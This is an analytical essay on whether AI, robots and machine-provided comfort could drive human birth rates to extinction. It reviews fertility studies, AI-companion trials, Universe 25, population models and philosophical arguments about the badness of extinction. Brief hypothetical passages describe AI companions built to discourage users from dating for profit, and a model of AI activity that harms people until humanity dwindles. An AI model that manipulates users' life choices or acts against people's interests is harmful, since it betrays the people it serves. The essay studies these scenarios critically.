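| Swedish lotteries (Cesarini and colleagues) | A single large payment | Small rise, clearer for men | Abundance, for people who mostly keep working |
| Alaska's dividend (Cowan and Douds) | A yearly payment to everyone | Rise of about 8% in the short term | Modest abundance, plus a reward for each child |
| US robots (Anelli and colleagues) | Automation of local industry | No overall change | Job loss, mainly among men |
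| European robots (Matysiak and colleagues) | Automation of local industry | Lower in industrial regions, sometimes higher in prosperous ones | Job loss and insecurity, with gains for some |
| AI model (Wabenga Yango) | A simulated improvement in AI | Marginal rise | Abundance, in theory only |

People in a post-scarcity society would have money, like the lottery winners, and no jobs, like the displaced workers. None of these studies covers both conditions together. The workers in the robot studies lost income and status while most people still had jobs. If nobody had a job, being without one would not make people poor and might not be humiliating. The money studies are therefore the better guide to how material comfort affects births, and they show either a small rise or no change.

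### AI companions

The stories about artificial lovers suggest that machines could also lower births by keeping people out of relationships. People in rich countries are already less likely to form couples than they used to be. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* (January 2025) calculated that if Americans had kept marrying and living together at the rates of a decade earlier, the US fertility rate would have risen instead of falling. But the decline in couples began well before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation.

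AI companions are now common enough to matter. In *Counterfeit Connections* (February 2025), Brian Willoughby and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults. Among those aged 18 to 30, 31 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women said they had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. The question included anyone who had ever done so, so most of these people may have tried it only briefly, out of curiosity. The survey also can't show whether the chatbot replaced a human partner, because lonely people are more likely to try one.

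Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (December 2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI company in future. They gained no measurable benefit to their mental or social health. An earlier trial by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (March 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who chose to use the chatbot most were lonelier and spent less time with other people, although loneliness could have led to the heavy use instead of the reverse.

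No causal study of AI companions and births appears to exist, and one would be hard to run. If 5 in every 100 people in the relevant age group had a child each year, and companions reduced that by a tenth, a trial would need about 29,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to keep the comparison group away from companions for a year or more.

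Elon Musk's company xAI launched Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, in July 2025. The next month, Musk posted that such companions would raise the birth rate, contrary to most people's intuition, and that xAI would program them to do so. He gave no evidence. A companion could help by giving shy people practice at conversation or encouraging them to go on dates. But a user who falls in love with a person may cancel the subscription, so a company that programmed its companions this way could lose customers.

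Studies have found that older technologies can lower or raise births. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) found that women in Brazil became about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year once their area received a television network whose soap operas mostly showed women with small families. Musk is therefore right that what people watch or talk to can influence how many children they have. In Germany, however, Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019) found that fast internet access raised births among highly educated women, apparently because it let them work from home. For these women, the time saved mattered more than the entertainment the internet also brought.

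### The mice of Universe 25

People who believe that comfort ends births often cite an experiment by John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In July 1968 he put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square, which he called Universe 25. It had unlimited food and water, no predators, little disease and 256 nesting boxes with room for 3,840 mice. Calhoun reported the results in *Death Squared* (1973).

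| Day | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–104 | The mice settled in, and the first litters were born. |
| 104–315 | The population doubled about every 55 days and reached 620. |
| 315–560 | Growth slowed to a doubling every 145 days or so. |
| 560 | The population peaked at 2,200. |
| About 600 | The last mice that survived infancy were born. |
| About 920 | The last pregnancy occurred. |

As the pen filled, young males could not find a place in the social order. Many gathered in the middle of the floor and attacked one another. Females who had to defend their own nests became aggressive and wounded or abandoned their young. Later generations included males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", who ate, slept and groomed themselves but did not fight or court. By June 1972 there were 122 mice left, all too old to breed, and he expected the last male to die the following year.

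The experiment is a poor test of plenty because the food supply never changed. The mice had as much as they could eat in the first year, when their numbers were growing fastest. But the colony became more crowded, and at its peak it had more than 300 mice for each square metre of floor, although some lived in boxes on the walls. Outside a laboratory, young mice that can't find a place leave, but these couldn't get out.

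Calhoun himself blamed social breakdown, which he thought came from too many mice competing for too few roles. That is closer to Dr Gall's theory in *R.U.R.* than to extinction by contentment. Edmund Ramsden and Jon Adams show in *Escaping the Laboratory* (2009) that other people soon turned his work into a general warning about overcrowded cities. Treating it as a warning about comfort stretches it further. Calhoun also had no comparison pen with scarce food or more space, so the whole conclusion rests on one colony of inbred mice.

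The most worrying result is that births did not recover when the crowding eased. Calhoun reported that his colleague Halsey Marsden moved small groups of the later mice into new pens with plenty of room, but they still failed to form a normal society or breed normally. They had grown up with mothers who rejected them and adults who attacked them, and had never learned how to behave with other mice. Their failure to recover resembles the claim that people dependent on machines could not reverse a decline, but the mice lacked the necessary skills because their upbringing was violent, rather than because it was easy.

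Crowding doesn't affect people in the same way. In 1970s experiments, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put people in small, packed rooms for hours and found that they did no worse at a range of tasks than people with more space. Crowding may still affect how many children people have. Amanda Rotella and colleagues (2021) found in data from 174 countries that fertility tended to fall as population density rose, even after they accounted for wealth and other factors. If density is part of the cause, a shrinking population would gradually remove it, unless the remaining people all moved to the same few cities.

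## Whether a falling population would reach zero

Birth rates are already below replacement level in most countries, but a population dies out only if they stay there for many generations and in every group. A fall from 8.2 billion people to 2 billion would transform the world but would still leave as many people as there were in the 1920s.

If the total fertility rate never changed, a simple formula would give the population after *n* generations:

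population = starting population × (fertility rate / 2.1)ⁿ

The table starts from 8.2 billion people and assumes 30 years per generation.

| Total fertility rate | Years to 1 million | Years to 10,000 | Years to one person | Generations to one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5,500 | 8,400 | 14,000 | 468 |
| 1.4 | 670 | 1,010 | 1,690 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 360 | 550 | 920 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 370 | 620 | 21 |

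At a fertility rate of 1.4, humanity would take about 1,690 years to die out, which is roughly the time since Constantine ruled the Roman Empire. The population would fall by billions early on and be small for most of that period. Anyone who predicts extinction from this rate has to assume that births will stay that low throughout, despite every change of religion, government and technology.

The formula also leaves out several factors that affect the timing. A population with many young adults keeps growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, which is why the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Later parenthood slows the decline. If people had children at 40 instead of 30, the 56 generations at a fertility rate of 1.4 would take 2,250 years.

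Longer lives would delay the decline but not stop it. If everyone lived to 160 instead of 80 but had the same number of children at the same ages, more generations would be alive at once, so the population would be larger at every date. At a rate of 1.4, however, each generation would still be a third smaller than the one before, and each point in the table would come only about a century later.

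The formula overestimates how long the last few hundred people would survive, because they might not find partners, might suffer from inbreeding, or might all catch the same disease. At a rate of 1.4, the formula gives about 460 years for a population to fall from 500 people to one, so an accident could bring extinction forward by centuries.

### Families that keep having children

The formula's most important simplification is to treat everyone as average. Suppose 1 per cent of people average 3 children, the other 99 per cent average 1, and the children in each group grow up to have the same average number as their parents.

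| Generation | Majority | Minority | Total, as % of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 47.1 | 1.4 | 48.6 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 17.6 |
| 13 | 0.0 | 103.2 | 103.2 |

The average fertility rate at the start is 1.02, so the simple formula predicts extinction in about 950 years. Instead, the population falls for five generations, to about 690 million, and then grows. After 13 generations, or 390 years, it is larger than at the start, and nearly everyone is descended from the original 1 per cent.

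This works only if enough of the minority's children keep the pattern. With 3 children each, at least 70 per cent must keep it (2.1 ÷ 3). If only 60 per cent did and the rest had one child each like everybody else, the minority would shrink by about 14 per cent a generation. Humanity would then take about 3,700 years to fall to one person.

Demographers and economists disagree about which case is closer to reality. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) used the United Nations' forecasting method but changed one assumption. The UN assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would settle around a long-term average, while Collins and Page assumed that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families.

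Their mechanism depends on larger families producing a larger share of the children. If one couple has 1 child and another has 3, the average family has 2 children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5, because three of the four children come from the larger one. Collins and Page assume a spread of family sizes in which the average child's family is one child larger than the average family. They set heritability, the share of the variation in family size that comes from genes, at 0.3. These assumptions add about 0.3 children to the fertility rate in every generation. A country with a fertility rate of 1.4 would pass 2.1 within three generations, after losing about half its people.

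On these assumptions, Collins and Page projected 12.4 billion people in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion under the UN's method. Fertility has since fallen faster than either projection allowed. They warned that their model assumes no new shocks or lifestyles that lower births, and they listed robotics, artificial intelligence and virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact as possible shocks. Those are the machines in the stories, so the model can't show that a population would recover from them. Collins and Page add that anything new would have to differ from the pressures that large families have already withstood, such as contraception and careers for women.

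Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known reply in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They point out that fertility in Collins and Page's model always rises once a country has completed its transition to small families, but it had not done so in rich countries over the previous half century. They also prove the general version of the 70 per cent rule. When nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside, the group grows only if its fertility, multiplied by the share of its children who also have high fertility, exceeds replacement.

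Arenberg and colleagues doubt that many groups will meet this condition, because fertility is falling even where it is high. In 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, women born later had fewer children by age 30. The same was true of all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. In the United States, religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s both had about 20 per cent fewer children than their counterparts born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

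They also give an example in which the population shrinks even though some outsiders join the high-fertility group. Women in that group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 per cent of those daughters stay in the group. Other women have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. The population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation. At that rate, a population of 8.2 billion would take more than 50,000 years to fall to one person, so inherited fertility can greatly delay extinction even where it doesn't prevent decline.

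Some groups, such as the Amish, pass the test today. They reject much modern technology and have roughly six children per family. About 85 per cent of the children stay in the church, so about five per family keep the pattern, far above 2.1. The Amish population has grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now. They could change, for instance if they ran short of farmland, and they rely on the hospitals and markets of the society around them. But they are a serious problem for any story in which machines end humanity by being irresistible, because people who refuse the machines would go on having children.

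Spears and Geruso (2025), two of Arenberg's co-authors, concentrate on decline in their later book, *After the Spike*. The title refers to a graph on which world population shoots up and then falls just as steeply. According to Morris's review, also titled *After the Spike*, they claim that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide choose to have too few children to replace themselves. They also claim that nobody yet knows how to stabilise a shrinking population, though they think humanity could find out. This is a strong case against assuming that numbers will level off by themselves, but a future can be more likely than any other and still be improbable, and a population can shrink for two hundred years and then recover.

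### A Great Filter

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, goes much further and calls extinction the "only plausible scenario". Dougan's preprint uses falling births to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term *Great Filter* in 1998 for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads among the stars. The obstacle may lie in the past, if life hardly ever begins, or in the future, if civilisations usually end before they can spread. Dougan thinks it lies ahead and that it is depopulation:

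1. The world's total fertility rate will fall to about 1.35 and stay there.
2. The population will drop to 10,000 by about the year 3000 and to one person by about 3600.
3. Births will not recover. Payments to parents don't work, and machines will prevent the hardship that might have changed people's minds.
4. People will reject cloning and other artificial ways of adding to their numbers.
5. Humanity will therefore die out, and other intelligent species will have done the same.

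The dates follow from the assumed rate, and the formula above gives similar ones. The rate is much less certain. It comes from fitting a curve to past fertility and extending it to 2500, although the world data shown go back only to 1960. Some of the supporting figures are also wrong or inconsistent. Dougan writes that fertility has fallen by about 0.5 a year since 2016, but that would have ended all births within five years, so the figure presumably refers to the whole period.

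Dougan argues that births won't recover because no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling trend. But the American fertility rate rose from 1.74 in 1976 to 2.12 in 2007, and the Czech rate rose from 1.13 in 1999 to 1.83 in 2021. Both later fell again, and part of each rise came from women having children they had postponed, so neither proves that a lasting recovery is likely. The Czech figures do show that a low rate can rise by more than a third without a catastrophe.

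The conclusion depends on ruling out the alternatives. Dougan considers continued growth, a decline followed by stability, repeated rises and falls, and extinction. He rates stability "unclear how" and rises and falls "possible but no evidence". But he also rates extinction only as "possible", and nobody has evidence of a thousand-year voluntary decline either. By the end, Dougan asks readers to take extinction seriously even if it is a remote possibility, which is a far more defensible claim. He never mentions inherited fertility or groups like the Amish.

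The prediction that people will reject artificial reproduction is doubtful too. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation when the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, but more than 10 million have been born since. Even if most people did object, the minority who didn't could rebuild the population.

To explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, depopulation would have to end almost all of them. If there had been 1,000 and each had a 99 per cent chance of dying out this way, the chance that none survived would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Depopulation would also have to end them before any settled other planets, and a decline lasting many centuries leaves plenty of time to try.

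Dougan anticipates the objection that a dying species could leave its machines to spread in its place. Because nobody sees such machines, Dougan infers that machines never become conscious and stop when their makers are gone. But a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to copy itself across the galaxy, and a conscious machine might not want to. *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1994), suggests that an advanced AI would find the idea of filling the universe with copies of itself mad and, worse, boring.

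### Humans and AI as two populations

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the human population can also fall to zero, but for a different reason. The model treats humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. Some AI activity helps people but slows the AI's own spread, while the rest harms people and only helps the AI spread. Natural selection can favour helpful AI if systems sometimes fail together and people repair the helpful ones first.

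The model gives human growth per generation as

growth = g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × h)

Here *g* is how fast the human population would grow without AI, *f* is the share of AI activity that helps people, *b* is the benefit of helpful activity, and *h* is the harm of the rest. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant.

Suppose *g* is 0.1, *b* and *h* are both 0.5, and *E* approaches 1. Human growth is then zero when 40 per cent of AI activity is helpful. Lo and Zhao prove that if AI without human help can multiply faster than people, the human population grows without limit when selection favours a helpful share above this threshold and dwindles to zero when the share is below it, even if some AI activity remains helpful.

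If AI cannot recover from failures by itself, however, the human population cannot fall to zero. As the population falls, people repair fewer systems, so AI shrinks and does less harm, and the population recovers. When AI can repair itself and people's ability to help depends on their numbers, chance can decide the outcome. One set of 1,000 simulated histories had the same starting point, and within ten human generations helpful activity had passed the level people needed in 52 per cent of them.

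These results assume that *g* is positive, meaning that the population would grow without AI. At a fertility rate of 1.4, *g* would be about −0.41. With the other numbers unchanged, more than 90 per cent of AI activity would have to be helpful to keep the population from shrinking. Below a fertility rate of about 1.27, the population would shrink even if AI were perfectly helpful. The protection that comes from AI needing human repairs would also disappear, because the population would keep shrinking after the AI had gone.

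Lo and Zhao don't model decisions about having children, and they assume that helping people makes the population grow. In a depopulation scenario, machines help people a great deal and births fall anyway, so *b* would be zero or negative. Their model therefore cannot show whether contented people would die out. The danger it describes is closer to competition for resources.

### What machines would change

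Without machines, a very small population would struggle, because a town of 2,000 people cannot supply its own surgeons, power engineers and microchip factories. As services failed, people might again need children as workers and as support in old age, and births might rise. Machines that kept everything running would remove that pressure, whereas Campbell's Machine deliberately brought the hardship back by leaving.

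But Ukraine's births are low despite its hardships, and hardship could just as easily kill the last few thousand people. Machines that grew food, treated disease and warned of asteroids would protect a small population from the accidents that the formula leaves out, giving it more time to recover. At 1.4 children per woman, a population of 10,000 would take about 680 years to fall to one person, and a few families who liked having children could reverse the decline at any point before then.

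Machines could also make having children much easier, for example with an artificial womb that would carry a baby outside anyone's body. In 2017, researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in fluid-filled bags, but the lambs had already spent most of a normal pregnancy inside their mothers. Nobody has grown a human baby from conception to birth this way.

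Removing pregnancy would not persuade someone who doesn't want to be a parent, and people who do want a child would still face about eighteen years of care. Household robots might therefore matter more than artificial wombs. Together, the two could allow a few enthusiasts to have families larger than is practical for almost anyone now. If 96 per cent of women averaged 1.4 children and the other 4 per cent had 20 each, the average would be 2.14, just above replacement. If half the children in those large families wanted the same, the enthusiasts' numbers would grow nearly fivefold each generation. It is unclear whether a child with 19 siblings and robot nurses would have a good life, or want to repeat it.

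Stored embryos would make even a complete end to births reversible. In July 2025, a baby was born in Ohio from an embryo that had been frozen since 1994. With artificial wombs, machines could use stored embryos to restart humanity after the last person had died, though somebody would have to raise the children. Doing so would not serve the goal of a machine that maximised only the welfare of people already alive, because nobody would be alive by then.

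### The Culture

Banks's Culture novels show a post-scarcity society whose people go on having children. The Culture has about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Conscious machines called Minds run its ships and habitats, factories need no workers, and people work only as a hobby. Most people have glands that release drugs into the blood whenever they wish, with no side effects or addiction. In some past eras, people spent much of their lives in virtual worlds. The Culture has lasted about nine thousand years, although by the reasoning in most depopulation stories it should have emptied long ago.

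Banks describes a custom in the Culture that each person should give birth to one child. Everyone can do so because people can change sex over about a year. A generation of 1,000 people would therefore have 1,000 children, which is exactly replacement and equivalent to two children per woman in an ordinary population. One child per couple would instead halve each generation. Banks writes that in practice the population grows slowly. People usually live for 350 to 400 years, so even at replacement there would be about 80 billion births a year, although children would be a small part of the population.

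As fiction, the Culture is only a limited counterexample to the idea that comfort, pleasure and capable machines must end births. Banks doesn't explain why the custom of each person bearing one child survives. The Culture has no laws, so nobody enforces it. If one person in ten ignored it, each generation would be a tenth smaller than the last unless others had more children.

Banks writes that if everyone in the Culture chose to spend most of their time drugged, people would know that reality had become unappealing and would try to improve it. He doesn't apply this to births, but a society that thought this way could respond to a fall in births by asking what had made family life less attractive, before deciding whether anything needed to change.

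## Whether a painless and chosen end would be bad

Whether a society needs to do anything about falling births depends on whether the extinction they lead to would be bad. Suppose everyone who wants a child can have one, every life is comfortable, and births stay at 1.4 per woman until the last person dies peacefully around the year 3700.

An outcome can be bad even if nobody has done wrong, as when a drought ruins a harvest. So someone could think that every couple had the right to stay childless and still think that the end of humanity was a great loss.

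### The case that nobody is worse off

Nobody in this future dies sooner than they otherwise would. Nobody violates anyone's rights either, provided that only people who exist at some time can have rights. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) argues that people who never exist cannot join a social contract or hold rights that limit what living people do. People who are never born also lose nothing, because they never exist to be deprived of a life.

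James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues against the objection that humanity could have lasted longer, saying that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when it ends. He reasons that humanity must end at some point, since the stars will eventually burn out, so people can only choose when, and some generation has to be the last.

Lenman still thinks people have good reason to care about extinction. He compares their dismay to that of a couple who planned a family and then find they cannot have children. People want successors who will remember them and continue what they valued. He considers this wish reasonable, but it belongs to particular people at a particular time and should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

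Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, shows that this wish gives people more reason to continue than Lenman's argument suggests. Suppose the fiftieth generation from now would be the last. If it has children, it gains because its projects continue. The fifty-first generation then becomes the last, but it has no complaint, because otherwise it would never have existed. The same reasoning then applies to that generation.

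Handfield nevertheless expects that humanity will one day have an impartial reason to stop. The longer a species exists, the more likely it is to face conditions so bad that it would be better if nobody lived through them. Machines that kept life comfortable would delay those conditions.

### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), David Benatar goes further than Lenman and argues that coming into existence always harms a person. His argument compares a life with never existing.

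| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody misses it |

Never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, and no worse when it comes to pleasure, because the missing pleasure makes nobody worse off. This holds however much pleasure the life would have contained, so even a life that is blissful except for a single pinprick harms the person who lives it.

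Benatar defends the asymmetry mainly by its power to explain four common judgements:

- People have a duty not to create a miserable child, but no duty to create a happy one.
- A child's likely suffering is a reason not to have it, but it is odd to have a child for that child's own benefit.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it. Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they did not.
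- People are rightly sad about suffering in distant countries, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) summarises David Benatar's conclusion that people have a strong moral reason to bring about human extinction by permissible means, such as not having children, but never by murder or forced abortion. Voluntary depopulation is close to what he recommends.

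The main objection is that the table uses two standards. If the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, the absence of pleasure should be bad even when nobody exists to miss it. A symmetrical table would make a sufficiently happy life better than never existing. Benatar replies that his critics would then need another explanation for all four judgements.

Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts Benatar's asymmetry but denies that his conclusion follows. Draper holds that pain is bad whether or not the person ever exists, while a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. Suppose Jane's life would contain 100 points of pleasure and 10 of pain. If she exists, both count, so her life scores 90, compared with 0 for never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value, so the life she might have had scores −10, compared with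 0. Draper sees no reason to prefer one way of scoring to the other and concludes that neither outcome is better.

Draper's method has the advantage of being consistent with the common belief that a very good life is not worse than no life. Benatar rejects that belief, so this will not persuade him, but the method shows that someone can accept his four judgements without having to welcome extinction.

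Machine-made comfort weakens Benatar's case against having children, which depends on every life containing at least some pain. If machines could prevent all pain, never existing would have no advantage, and his asymmetry between pain and pleasure would give nobody a reason to stop having children.

### The loss of future lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild, and civilisation might then last vastly longer than it has so far. Billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued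 Human Survival*, so the important difference seems to be whether others survive them.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a similar comparison on the public in 2019, with a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Only about a quarter of respondents thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone made the greater difference. When the survivors would go on to build a far better world, about three-quarters did. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half did, so removing the violence made more people notice the loss of the future.

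At a fertility rate of 1.4, the world's population would fall by 99 per cent in about 340 years, to 82 million. If it then held steady for a million years, about a trillion people would live during that time, nearly nine times as many as have ever lived. If it kept shrinking, almost none of those people would be born. But Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors' numbers recover. On the total view, a population that stayed at 82 million forever would also be a huge loss, because only 1 per cent as many people would live as at today's numbers.

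One argument against a painless, chosen end is that it would prevent good future lives. On a person-affecting view this argument fails, because a life that nobody lives is not a loss to anyone. For people who do count those lives, machine-made contentment does not weaken the argument, since the better the machines make life, the more each missing life would have been worth.

### Whether the last people could be content

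Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, makes an argument that depends only on people who exist. By the afterlife he means the continued life of other people after one's own death. He first imagines an asteroid that will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die, then turns to the infertile world of *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has to die early. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Many projects pay off only after the people working on them have died. Cancer research is an example.
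2. Other projects need a future audience, or exist to keep a tradition or community going.
3. If nobody comes afterwards, these projects lose much of their point.
4. Even books, music and food might give less pleasure, because people understand a good life as part of a longer human history.
5. People would therefore lose confidence in much of what they do, although the fact that everyone now alive will die has no such effect on them.

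Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. He expects "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair" in an infertile world.

He does not find it credible that the last generation would face the end calmly, even if robots cared for them in old age, and he doubts that growing up as the last generation would make it easier. If he is right, the comfortable ending that most depopulation stories describe could not happen, and a machine that served only the living would have a strong reason to encourage births.

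A machine could still make people content by altering their minds. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe humanity will continue. He expects that, before taking it, people would much rather humanity actually continued than just believe that it would. The loss would remain, but people who took the drug would not know about it.

Scheffler's evidence, however, is mostly his own sense of how people would react, supported by a novel. He says he is describing only himself and people who share his attitudes. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, objects that a good deal of value and meaning might remain in Scheffler's scenarios. Scheffler accepts that friendship and relief from severe pain would still matter.

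Slow decline also differs from sudden infertility. In James's novel, everyone alive knows that the end is near, whereas at a fertility rate of 1.4 nearly every generation has successors. Suppose people need to expect another 460 years of human history for their projects to have a point. Only about 500 people would be alive when the expected time first fell below that, and they and all their descendants would number roughly 1,500. Each might suffer as much as Scheffler predicts, but sudden infertility would do the same to billions.

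The philosopher Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's projects matter only because the next generation's do, then the failure of the last generation's projects undermines all the earlier ones. Handfield avoids this by assuming that a project needs successors for a substantial period, but not for ever. This seems right for most projects. A doctor who cured cancer in 2030 would have prevented centuries of suffering even if humanity ended in 3700.

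### The value of humanity itself

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains that Frick places humanity alongside natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. People who respond properly to such things are disposed to make sure they survive.

Frick's argument does not imply that there should be as many people as possible, because a world that always has one billion people preserves humanity just as well as one that always has ten billion. The argument therefore avoids many of the difficulties of the total view, while still explaining why the last birth matters more than an ordinary fall in population.

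Lenman's supporters could reply that a valuable thing need not last as long as possible. A symphony is not better for being twice as long, and humanity could have a rich history and then end well. Frick's supporters can answer that a symphony is complete when it ends, but a human history that ends because people stopped having children may not have reached a natural conclusion.

Even if humanity is worth preserving, it is also unclear how much anyone can be required to do to preserve it. A city might tax people to repair a cathedral, but it should not force them to carry the stones. Likewise, a government might be justified in paying for childcare, but it would not be justified in making a woman have a child.

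Any value humanity has apart from people's happiness may still depend a great deal on how machines keep them content. If humanity is valuable partly for its art, science and moral judgement, machines that left people comfortable but incapable could destroy much of that value long before the last person died. The incurious people in Campbell's "Twilight" have already lost some of it.

### What people have agreed to

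Free choice protects couples from blame, but people can choose every step towards an outcome that they never chose as a whole. A decline might come about in any of these ways:

- **A shared decision.** Everyone considers the end of humanity and endorses it.
- **Separate choices.** People decide only about their own families, and nobody endorses the total.
- **Machine influence.** People make the choices, but machines have shaped what they want or believe.

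Some stories fit none of these because people lose the ability to have children without having agreed to it.

| Story | Why births stop or dwindle | What people agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Refusal, according to Alquist; barrenness, according to Nana | Separate choices if Alquist is right, nothing if Nana is |
| "Twilight" | Sterility | Nothing |
| *The Joy Makers* | Nearly everyone lies in a sealed cell full of dreams | Machine influence, with little chance to refuse |
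| *Saturn's Children* | People lose interest in having children | Separate choices, perhaps influenced by robots built to please |
| *Mockingbird* | Infertility caused by pills | Being calm, but not being infertile |

None of these stories shows people deciding together that humanity should end. Metzinger's machine might bring about such a decision if it persuaded humanity to end peacefully, but people might be unable to find the flaw in an argument from something so much cleverer than they are.

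A shared decision would also be hard to keep. If 10,000 people remained and each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agreed would be about 1 in 22,000. The dissenters could have children unless somebody stopped them, and those children could decide for themselves. Nearly everyone in each new generation would therefore have to agree for humanity to end by free choice.

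A chosen end is far more likely to come from couples' separate choices about family size than from a collective decision, and separate choices do much less to justify it. Suppose 90 per cent of people want humanity to continue, yet women have 1.4 children on average. Nobody is being inconsistent, because one more child would barely change humanity's chances of surviving. Couples have chosen the size of their own families without the public ever agreeing to extinction. The public could decide together by voting on whether to give parents more help, which would not force anybody to have children.

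A choice can still be free when machines influence it, just as it can when parents, priests and advertisers influence how many children people have. The influence becomes a serious problem when it is hidden, or when people would object if they understood it. Suppose a company designed its artificial companions to discourage users from dating, so that they would keep paying. A user who stayed single for life might be content, but she would have signed up for a companion without agreeing to be discouraged from dating.

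Even a unanimous, fully informed decision would not answer every objection, because the living can accept only their own share of the loss. Their consent would not make up for the loss of the future lives that concern Parfit or the final value that concerns Frick, just as the owners of a great painting could all agree to burn it and still destroy something valuable.

### Machines as successors

The loss might be smaller if humanity left successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. People would benefit from their work for a time, but eventually the machines would pursue their own goals while people faded away like elderly parents. He thinks little need be lost, because the machines would inherit human culture. He also imagines people joining the machines by having a robot surgeon replace their brains, piece by piece,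 with a computer simulation.

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Eric Dietrich argues that people should build machines with humanity's good qualities but without its worst ones, and then allow themselves to go extinct. He thinks evolution has built tendencies towards rape, child abuse and other cruelty into human beings, so education cannot remove them.

Evolution may explain why people are capable of violence without making any particular amount of it inevitable. Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the Middle Ages, far too quickly for genetic change to be the main reason. Dietrich's argument also supports building good machines more than it supports human extinction. If the machines were as kind and capable as he hopes, they could live alongside people and help restrain them.

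Dietrich considers the objection that machines with a purely scientific outlook would feel no awe and so create no art or profound science. He replies that they would still face the unsolved problems of philosophy, including their own consciousness, and that these would inspire wonder. Here he assumes that the machines would be conscious.

He relies on *computationalism*, the theory that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a machine running the right program would have a mind. Some consciousness researchers disagree. Under integrated information theory, for example, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost none even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assumed that the right computations would be enough for consciousness and listed signs of it to look for in AI.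 They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

A machine's behaviour cannot easily show whether it is conscious, because a machine trained on human writing can describe feelings even if it has none. If nobody were conscious after the last human died, the world would be what Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children", full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

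A simple calculation might still favour the machines. Suppose humanity could leave behind either 10 billion people or 100 billion machines, whose lives would be equally good if the machines are conscious. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they are, the machines have an expected value of 20 billion good lives, twice that of the people. But there would be an 80 per cent chance of leaving no good lives at all. While the question remains open, keeping some people alive alongside the machines would allow some good lives to continue even if the machines are not conscious.

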